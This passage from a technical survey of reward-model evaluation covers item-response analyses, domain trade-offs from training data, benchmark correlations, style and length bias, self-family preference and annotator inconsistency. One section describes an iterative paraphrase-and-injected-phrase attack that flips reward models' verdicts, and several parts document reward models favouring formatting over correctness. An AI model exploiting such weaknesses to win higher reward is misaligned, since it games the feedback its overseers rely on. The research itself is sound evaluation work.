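Few of the relevant studies run a formal test, and the formal tests covered here don't use reward-model benchmarks. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of model separately to people's and language models' ratings of 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. They also measured how far the ratings of each summary, on each aspect of quality, differed from the fitted model's predictions. The rank correlation between people's and language models' results on this measure was only 0.09. People and language models can therefore partly agree about quality while having trouble with different cases. This comparison doesn't test whether the two groups share the same item parameters.

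Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, examined whether AI judges rate the same way when their instructions contain added typos or line breaks. They did not examine whether judges favour long answers, answers in certain positions or their own writing, which they left to future work on differential item functioning (DIF).

| Study | What it compares | Kind of evidence |
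|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models on HarmBench | Formal DIF test |
| Dhar and colleagues | Translated items and their English originals | Formal DIF test |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | AI ratings of comments about different groups | Formal test against a human scale |
| Cong and colleagues | Human and AI ratings of summaries | Separate models, no formal invariance test |
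| Choi and colleagues | AI judges under reworded instructions | Stability measures, no DIF test |
| *Who and What?* | Ratings by demographic groups | Group gaps, no DIF test |
| Malik and colleagues | Reward models by domain and starting model | Gaps in scores and rankings |
| Land and Bikel | Reward models across benchmarks | Ability profiles, no DIF test |

### Where reward models do better than their own average

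Land and Bikel, whose audit of answer keys also estimated each model's ability, looked for models that were unusually strong or weak on particular benchmarks. They kept every item's parameters fixed, estimated a separate ability for each model on each part of each benchmark, and subtracted the model's average. A positive difference means the model does better on that part than its results elsewhere would suggest.

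All six reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on multiple-choice versions of the maths tests GSM8K and MATH. The deviations were typically between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale where abilities across all 114 models have a standard deviation of 1. For example, on a two-answer item with difficulty 0, discrimination 2 and a floor of 50%, a model of average ability is right 75% of the time. A model with an ability 0.35 higher is right 83% of the time, and one with an ability 0.35 lower is right 67% of the time.

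A reward model's score on preference items is likely to overstate how well it would do on factual multiple-choice questions, compared with general language models of the same overall ability. Land and Bikel attribute this to specialisation in the format. Reward models learn from full replies to users, which look quite different from bare multiple-choice options. The profile therefore isn't clear evidence that reward models know fewer facts. It also isn't a DIF test, because the item parameters are estimated from all the models together and don't vary between groups. Each model's deviations are measured from its own average, so some have to be negative even if the model is excellent at everything.

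### What training data and the starting model change

Malik and colleagues' experiments show more directly how an improvement can fail to carry over. They trained reward models on each of two collections of preference pairs and on both combined. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs from public datasets. The table shows RewardBench 2 scores for the best reward models trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model.

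| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Math | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Safety | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Focus | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Ties | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Average | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

Switching the training data from Tulu to Skywork raises the reward model's average score by 3.2 points but lowers its Factuality score by 11.4. The average rises only because of Focus, the domain that tests whether the model prefers on-topic answers. Across the other five domains, the Skywork-trained model averages 61.3 and the Tulu-trained model averages 61.9.

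The same thing happened with all five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that Malik and colleagues trained on each collection. Each time, the Skywork data raised the average score and the Safety and Focus scores but lowered Factuality by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Each column of the table shows the best of several training runs, so a difference of a point or two could be luck, but drops this large in all five models are not. A developer who chose the data by the average would get a reward model that is clearly worse at spotting factual errors. Training on both collections together recovers most of the lost Factuality and keeps most of the gain in Focus, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

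Domain scores also depend on the starting model. When trained on both collections, a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores 71.6 on Math, compared with 61.7 for one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9 for one based on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Qwen models are good at maths, and the reward model seems to inherit this. On Safety, the small Llama-based model scores higher than the Qwen-based one, 89.6 to 79.8. A higher Math score can therefore come from what the starting model already knew, without any better grasp of what users want.

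The stage of training matters as well. Malik and colleagues built reward models on versions of Tulu 3 8B from successive training stages. The reward model built on the version after DPO scored higher on Math than the one built on the earliest version (62.8 versus 57.9) but lower on Safety (86.0 versus 89.8). These differences don't show up in the averages, which were nearly the same (68.7 versus 68.2).

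### Do the benchmarks rank reward models alike?

Malik and colleagues published scores for 17 of their reward models on RewardBench 2 and four other tests, enough for a small check of whether the benchmarks agree. Nine of the 17 are strong models that come from the same family as the policy the team later trained with them, and were trained on similar prompts. The team calls these models on-policy. Eight of the nine score between 55.5 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and the other scores 49.8.

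Across the eight models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.97 with RewardBench, 0.88 with RM-Bench and 0.74 with PPE's correctness items, but at −0.16 with PPE's human votes. The four tests with answer keys based mostly on correctness or built-in flaws agree fairly well with each other, but none of them predicts how well these models match the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if correctness and majority choice were different constructs.

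With only eight models, these correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. The usual 95% interval around −0.16 runs from about −0.78 to 0.61, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or quite high. The interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.47 to 0.98. The table shows how the results change with the choice of models.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 with RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 with PPE human votes |
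|---|---|---|
| Eight strong on-policy models | 0.88 | −0.16 |
| With the ninth | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| All but three deliberately bad models | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| All 17 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Adding one model changes the correlation with human votes from slightly negative to moderately positive. Including the three bad models raises it to 0.89, because even the crudest test can detect a reward model so weak that it scores 6.1 on RewardBench 2.

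The opposite problem is that scores from similar models vary little, which can hide a correlation. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) held an AI judge's error rate at 4.72% and raised a reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. But narrow range can't fully explain the results for the eight reward models. Their scores span similar ranges on PPE's human votes (2.9 points) and RM-Bench (3.2 points), yet only RM-Bench tracks RewardBench 2.

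The eight models are also similar, since all are built on versions of Tulu 3 8B. The three that score highest on RewardBench 2 are the only three whose training data included the Skywork collection. They average 8.3 points more than the other five on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 more on RM-Bench, but 0.3 less on PPE's human votes. The check therefore mostly tests a single change in training data, which helped on the first two tests but not on the third. Two of the three also started from a later version of Tulu than the others, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

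The narrow range is still the relevant one for a developer choosing between good reward models, because nobody is considering a model trained on flipped preferences. The check needs more models from more families within that range, and it needs to allow for chance. *BenchBrowser* (2026) does this for general benchmarks by comparing the agreement between two sets of items with the agreement that a random subset of the same size would give. Some sets on the same topic still disagreed more than chance would explain, and a few reversed the order of the models.

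### What an average over domains means

An average score can measure one underlying ability, or it can be an index that combines unrelated things. If it measures one ability, the domains should mostly rise and fall together, and a model's overall ability should be enough to predict its results on individual items. An index, such as a cost-of-living index, doesn't have to meet these conditions, but its weights need justification. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a general knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average over questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is the better sign of intelligence. RewardBench 2 avoids this by weighting its domains equally, but equal weights also need justification.

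Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single ability explains HarmBench results by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. The best statistical model with one refusal ability gave the hidden results a typical probability of about 72%. A model with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests, gave them about 77%, even though it had fewer parameters. HarmBench's score therefore blends several tendencies. RewardBench 2's average probably does too, because the benchmark covers a wider range of tasks and its domain scores moved in opposite directions when Malik and colleagues changed the training data. A formal test with a separate ability for each domain would settle this.

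Two models with nearly identical total scores can't necessarily do the same things. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyzes 1,348 language models on a set of reasoning problems and describes two whose totals differ by 14 out of 5,761 items. It traces part of the difference between models to how well each does on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No".

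One remedy is to report the weakest domain score next to the average. A near-perfect Safety score can offset a poor instruction-following score in the average, but a policy trained on both kinds of prompt still gets bad feedback on the instruction prompts. Frick and colleagues also found that low-end scores across domains were more informative about the trained policy than averages. The table applies this idea to the five models with the highest averages among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. Its last column gives each model's largest shortfall from the best score any of the 21 achieved in the same domain.

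| Model | Average | Weakest domain | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 12.2 (Math) |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 17.1 (Math) |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 48.8 | 18.2 (Math) |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 50.6 | 15.8 (Math) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 17.9 (Focus) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rises from fifth to second when models are ranked by their weakest domain. That domain is precise instruction following for all 21 models, so this is the same as ranking them on precise instruction following alone. The domain has only 160 items, so a score near 64 has a standard error of almost 4 points, and the 4.4-point gap between Gemini and the Skywork model could easily be chance. It also has the largest share of suspect answer keys in the benchmark.

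The shortfall column corrects for differences in difficulty between domains. By that measure Gemini is fourth of the five models, and its main weakness is Focus, where it scores 80.5 and the best model scores 98.4. However, one exceptional score can make every other model look weak in that domain. Math is the largest shortfall for the other four models in the table because Gemini has the record Math score of 89.8.

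## Whether scores hold across response styles

An answer's style includes its length, tone, formatting and vocabulary. If a user's question doesn't call for a particular style, the reward model should judge the content and not prefer a wrong answer because it has headings. If the user asks for a certain style, or describes a situation that calls for one, the style also affects how good the answer is. A reward model can be able to ignore irrelevant style without being able to judge style when it matters, and vice versa.

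*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the example of explaining armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Suppose we add a third answer that is long and chatty but wrongly counts picking a pocket as armed robbery. The table shows how two imaginary reward models might score the three answers.

| Request | Reward model | Short, formal | Long, chatty | Long, chatty, wrong |
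|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is armed robbery?" | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Definition for legal documents | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation for teenagers | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Model A always ranks the right answers above the wrong one, but its scores don't reflect which right answer suits the lawyer and which suits the teenagers. Model B's scores do, but on the plain question it favors long answers so heavily that it ranks the wrong one above the correct short definition.

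### RM-Bench's grid of styles

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore style. To build it, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the Markdown (the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points) from its long, formatted answers, then summarise the plain versions to get the short ones. Each prompt has nine pairs of answers, which fall into three groups.

| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long, with Markdown |
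|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Long | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Long, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label. *Patterning in Practice* explains that a reward model that relies on content should do well on all three, while one that relies on length or formatting should do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. In 2024, most leading models showed the second pattern.

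| Reward model, 2024 | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average but did worse than chance on the hard pairs. Its accuracies on the three groups of pairs allow a rough estimate of how much style affected its scores. If the score gaps between right and wrong answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in all three groups, an accuracy of 74.7% on the normal pairs implies an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations in favour of the right answer. The same assumption gives an average gap of 1.23 on the easy pairs and −0.09 on the hard pairs. By this estimate, richer style shifted the gap by about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations,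 roughly as much as being right did.

The average hides this because a bonus for style raises accuracy on easy pairs and lowers it on hard ones. Nemotron was only 0.6 points behind the Skywork model on average but 9.5 points ahead on the hard pairs. High accuracy on the hard pairs doesn't prove that a model is neutral about style, though. SOLAR did better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, which suggests that it favoured short, plain answers.

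Giving style its own score didn't solve the problem. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Some newer models have closed most of the gap. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2025, gets 86.5% of the hard pairs right, and its average of 92.8 implies about 96% on the rest. Part of that gain may come from agreeing with wrong answer keys, which are common in the hard chat pairs. But among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and scored on RM-Bench in 2025, the best averaged 71.2, barely above the 2024 leader.

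Liu and colleagues also looked at whether a reward model's preference for style carries over to the policy trained with it. They took four reward models trained on different preference data, along with the policies PPO had produced with them, and compared each policy's results on Arena-Hard's user requests with and without a correction for length and formatting. The correction lowered scores less for policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat. We would expect this, but the evidence is thin, since four models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24.

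### Rewording the same answers

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some alterations follow a template, for example adding spaces around every punctuation mark. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. A third kind targets one domain, for example by shortening the variable names in both programs being compared.

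The tests covered seven scalar and three generative reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Accuracy dropped sharply in models of both types and all sizes, sometimes to below the 50% expected from guessing. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the transformations changed the ranking as well as the scores.

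In every RewardBench maths item, the right answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can identify the right answer from its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. That model could still use the mathematics to some extent, but a good part of its original score came from the formatting.

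Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own. The standard one learned to predict human ratings. The regularised one had a second goal, which was to give an answer y and a paraphrase ỹ the same score. For a human rating s, its loss is

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where α sets how much the second goal counts.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Standard, transformed | Regularised, original items | Regularised, transformed |
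|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model's score fell by 9 to 21 points. Much of that drop comes from transformations that change more than style, such as adding comments that label each line of the correct program "bad". Paraphrasing alone lowered the score by 5 to 12 points, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording.

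The standard model scores higher than the regularised model in all four sections of RewardBench on the original items, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would choose it. On the transformed items, however, the regularised model scores higher in three of the four sections. It also did better when the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers from the same policy, or to pick answers for further training. A language-model judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of these comparisons.

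*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much higher failure rates because it searches for rewordings that flip the reward model's verdict. The search starts from answer pairs that the model judges correctly. It finds the five tokens in each answer that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points while trying to keep the meaning. These steps repeat until the verdict flips, up to 15 times. A second attack adds a warning to the better answer, for example that it may be misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that flipped on two datasets, Anthropic's HH (human judgments about harmlessness) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

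| Reward model | HH, paraphrase | HH, added phrases | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 33.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 99.4 |

The 41% rate is the share of correct verdicts that a determined search can flip, not the chance that a typical paraphrase will flip one. The TruthfulQA rates deserve less weight because the Skywork models initially judged only 28.4% of those pairs correctly, far below chance, so the flips come from an unusual minority of the pairs.

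Some of the flips may be justified. A reader who sees a warning that an answer may be misleading has some reason to mark it down. Paraphrasing can also change an answer's quality. In one published example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original answer gently suggests deep breathing, while the paraphrase opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". The advice is the same, but the tone is worse, and tone matters a lot in a reply to that message.

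### When the user asks for a style

RMGAP, from May 2026, tests whether a reward model responds to the style a user wants. It has 1,097 instances in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each trait has five levels, and any two answers must differ by at least eight levels in total across the five traits. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be best. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making twelve prompts per instance.

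Each of the four answers is the right one for a quarter of the prompts, so a reward model can't succeed by picking the answer that is best overall. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers the same way would get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right, and Model A in the armed robbery example would do no better.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model that ranked all four answers at once, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. Both scores are well above chance, but even the best model on the best-of-four test picked the wrong answer about half the time. Without human scores on the same items, it's hard to know how many of these errors are due to the reward models, since some prompts may suit more than one answer.

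The table compares five scalar reward models on the two skills.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RMGAP, pairs | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 45.1 | 61.9 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 68.0 | 46.6 |

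The two skills are related, since the weakest models on one test are also the weakest on the other. But they improve at very different rates, and most of the recent progress on style has been in ignoring it. Between the first and second generations of Skywork's Llama-based model, accuracy rose by 40 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and by 3 points on RMGAP's pairs. The second-generation Qwen-based model is 16 points behind the Llama-based one on the hard pairs but slightly ahead on RMGAP.

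DPO policies fit the same pattern. On RM-Bench, they beat scalar reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points in all four of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. But on RMGAP, the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B gets 55.4% of pairs right, compared with 62.7% for the scalar reward model from the same family. The two results come from different generations of models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

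### Accurate but inconsistent

RMGAP also measures consistency. A reward model is consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings. There are 24 possible orders, so three random rankings would have a 1 in 576 chance of all matching.

Suppose the lawyer's request has three phrasings and the right answer is F. A reward model ranks the answers F, P, Q, T for the first phrasing, F, Q, P, T for the second, and F, P, T, Q for the third. It puts F first every time, so its accuracy is perfect, both in pairs and in best-of-four. Its consistency is zero because the order of the other three answers changes with each phrasing. Conversely, a reward model that ignores the prompt is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy is no better than chance.

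Qwen3-235B gets 69.77% of pairs right, almost the same as the best scalar model, but its consistency is 16.34%, compared with 57.95% for the scalar model. Some of the consistency gap may come from answer order rather than wording, because Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before the model ranked them, and language models can be sensitive to order.

Inconsistent scores matter less in best-of-N sampling than in policy-gradient training. Best-of-N sampling uses only the top-scoring answer, so changes in the order of the others do no harm. In policy-gradient training, every answer's score affects the policy, so inconsistent scores would push the policy in different directions when two users ask for the same thing in different words.

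### Leaning toward one's own family

Language models also have recognisable writing styles, which may be why reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were trained from and its relatives. Because reward models score on different scales, Malik and colleagues measured this preference by converting each one's scores into ranks and comparing the ranks that different reward models gave to the same answers.

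Comparing how different reward models rank the same answers controls for the quality of those answers. If Qwen writes well, every reward model should rank its answers highly, so a high rank alone isn't evidence of bias. But if Qwen-based reward models gave Qwen's answers an average rank of 2.5 and other reward models gave the same answers an average rank of 3, the difference would have to come from the reward models.

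Malik and colleagues found such differences for reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They call the differences statistically significant but show their size only in a chart. The differences persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had a separate effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu collection, which includes answers written by Tulu, scored Tulu's answers higher.

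*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites studies in which language-model judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Its own analysis found no preference for a judge's own model, but it covered only one pair of companies and couldn't rule out an effect of that size. Another study it cites found that judges rate predictable text higher no matter who wrote it. If reward models do the same, their bias may be a preference for familiar wording.

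Reward models' preference for answers from a particular model family probably has little effect on their RewardBench 2 scores. In precise instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so this preference can't determine which one a reward model picks. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues tested both this arrangement and one that mixed answers from different models. The two versions were about equally hard, and reward models' scores on them correlated above 0.85. Even with that correlation, one family of reward models could gain a few points on a benchmark where a single model wrote most of the right answers.

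### Do the tests separate style from quality?

RM-Bench and reWordBench assume that rewriting an answer changes its style but not its quality. That assumption is doubtful for RM-Bench's chat items, because shortening an answer can remove what the user asked for. The short correct answers average 40 tokens, and the long plain ones average 351. In each of the two long styles, the wrong chat answers are also about 16% longer than the right ones, so even the normal pairs aren't fully matched in length.

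The maths items are a clearer test of style bias than the chat items, because their short answers are a bit under half as long as the formatted ones and a solution with the wrong result is wrong however well it reads. The 2024 Skywork model got only 28.4% of the hard maths pairs right. Lost content can't explain such a low score, so the bias toward style was real, even if the chat items exaggerate it.

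*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids the problem of rewriting by using real answers, in 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the human voter preferred the shorter one. The test's weakness is that the shorter answer is always the preferred one, so a reward model that always chose it would score 100%.

Some people prefer long or well-formatted answers for good reasons. Headings make a long set of instructions easier to follow, and a fuller explanation is often more useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods of removing length bias made scores depend less on length. However, both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A reward model should therefore sometimes score an answer higher for its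 length or formatting, by an amount that depends on the person and the prompt.

A better test would combine the designs of RM-Bench and RMGAP. Each item would have a right and a wrong answer in every style, and people would check that the rewrites keep the same facts and level of detail. Each item would also have one request that leaves the style open, to test whether the reward model ignores style when it should, and one request for each style, to test whether it adapts. Real users would vote on pairs of answers with the same content in different styles, which would show how much they value each style when they haven't asked for one.

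The same language model should write both the right and wrong answers within an item, but the model should vary across items so that researchers can separately measure any preference for one model family. Styles should also vary one feature at a time. RM-Bench adds length first and then Markdown, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models may favour, including exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs.

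Such a test would need more than the 129 chat prompts in RM-Bench. Suppose a change of style turns 10% of a reward model's verdicts from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so its accuracy drops by 5 points. Detecting that drop four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, would take about 460 prompts.

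## Whether scores hold across groups of annotators

Suppose a benchmark's answer key consists of 300 votes, each on a different pair of answers. One group of people cast 200 of the votes, and a reward model agrees with 80% of them. A smaller group cast the other 100, and the model agrees with 50%, no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is then

$$\frac{200 \times 0.80 + 100 \times 0.50}{300} = \frac{210}{300} = 70\%$$

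A reward model can score 70% overall by agreeing with 70% of each group's votes, or by agreeing with one group much more than the other. A rise in the overall score can also hide this gap. Suppose one group casts two-thirds of the votes and the other casts one-third. If a new version of the model agrees with 86% of the larger group's votes and 44% of the smaller group's, accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, although the model is now worse than chance on the smaller group's votes.

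The 50% could have very different causes. The smaller group may want the opposite answer on half of the pairs. A reward model that picks the larger group's favourite 80% of the time would then match the smaller group on 80% of the pairs where the groups agree and 20% of the pairs where they differ, which averages 50%. Or the smaller group may have no preference and click at random, in which case no reward model could do better than 50%. A developer should teach the model the smaller group's wishes in the first case and ignore its votes in the second.

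### Four sources of disagreement

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses sixty years of survey research to separate such cases. The table adapts its scheme.

| Source of disagreement | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People have different values | Each person's answers stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and fit their other views | Represent the different views |
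| People read a word such as "helpful" differently | Compare how items work in different groups, or interview annotators | Fix the question |
| People make up a preference on the spot | Reword the question without changing its content | Ask better questions, and treat the answers with caution |
| People answer without having a preference | Ask the same question again later | Drop the answers or give them less weight |

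Repeating or rewording a question tests whether an annotator answers consistently. It can't detect whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently from one another, because each can apply their own interpretation consistently.

People often answer survey questions without having a preference. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on many policy issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with their later answers to the same question. Reward-model benchmarks seldom allow this comparison. For example, each pair in PPE's human-vote section has a single vote, so nobody can tell which of the four sources explains a vote that a reward model fails to predict.

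### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. They found 136 pairs of similar exchanges, about 20% of those they checked, in which the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these pairs, both exchanges had the same prompt, reply and model.

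They read those 44 cases and judged that 25 were answers given without a preference. In one of these, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that another 14 were preferences made up on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

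This is good evidence that some ratings mean very little, but it doesn't show how many. More than half of the 136 cases involved different replies, which may have deserved different ratings. A wider search of 43,933 similar pairs found a share of 55% rather than 20%. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to sort exchanges by whether people could have a preference about them.

In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about trafficking children. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings within seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three of the pairs equivalent, and in 16.7% of the comparisons on those three, the person's two ratings were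 more than 30 points apart.

In the most extreme case, a person gave 100 to one of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But the average ratings of those requests also differed by 15 points, so the raters may have seen a real difference. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is more convincing, because its average ratings were only about a point apart, yet 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart.

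### What a filter for consistency removes

A developer could respond by dropping inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and raises the average rating. They also report that the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

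The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. In the detailed results, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

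Even the 11% may overstate the filter's effect. Any change of annotators would flip some labels, and the results don't include a comparison with random halves. Li and colleagues also chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about, aiming to draw 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels. An ordinary dataset would have fewer labels close to flipping.

The filter didn't use the contradictions described above. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they then calculated

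$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

The random sets have as many prompts as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which counts as consistent. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much the ratings vary.

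The filter can drop careful annotators because prompts on one theme can deserve different ratings. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from a question about prevention to a request for instructions. If one annotator rates them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, the variance is 14. If another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the variance is 800. If random sets of five prompts have an average variance of 800 for both annotators, the ratios of themed to random variance are about 0.02 and 1. The filter would drop the second annotator, who distinguished between the prompts, and keep the first, who reacted mainly to the topic. Someone who clicked at random would also have a ratio near 1, so the measure doesn't separate careless annotators from careful ones.

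The filter could therefore remove real minority views, and it seems to favour one side, since annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues describe these annotators as permissive and unstable, but their measure can't establish instability.

Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter wouldn't remove any one demographic group, but it could still remove a viewpoint. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, yet demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Most lenient raters can't be identified by their traits, so checking the demographics of the remaining annotators wouldn't reveal that lenient views had been lost.

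A better test would show people the same prompts again after a gap. If lenient raters gave the same ratings again, the developer should keep their data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Predicting the split instead of the winner

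Developers can also keep all the votes and train a model to predict the split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models that judge pairs of answers. The judge states a probability p that a person would prefer answer B, then receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the sampled annotator chose B and 0 otherwise.

If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that always assigns B 100% scores 0.70 on average, while one that assigns it 70% scores 0.79, the highest possible average. Ordinary accuracy is the same for both judges, because both favour B.

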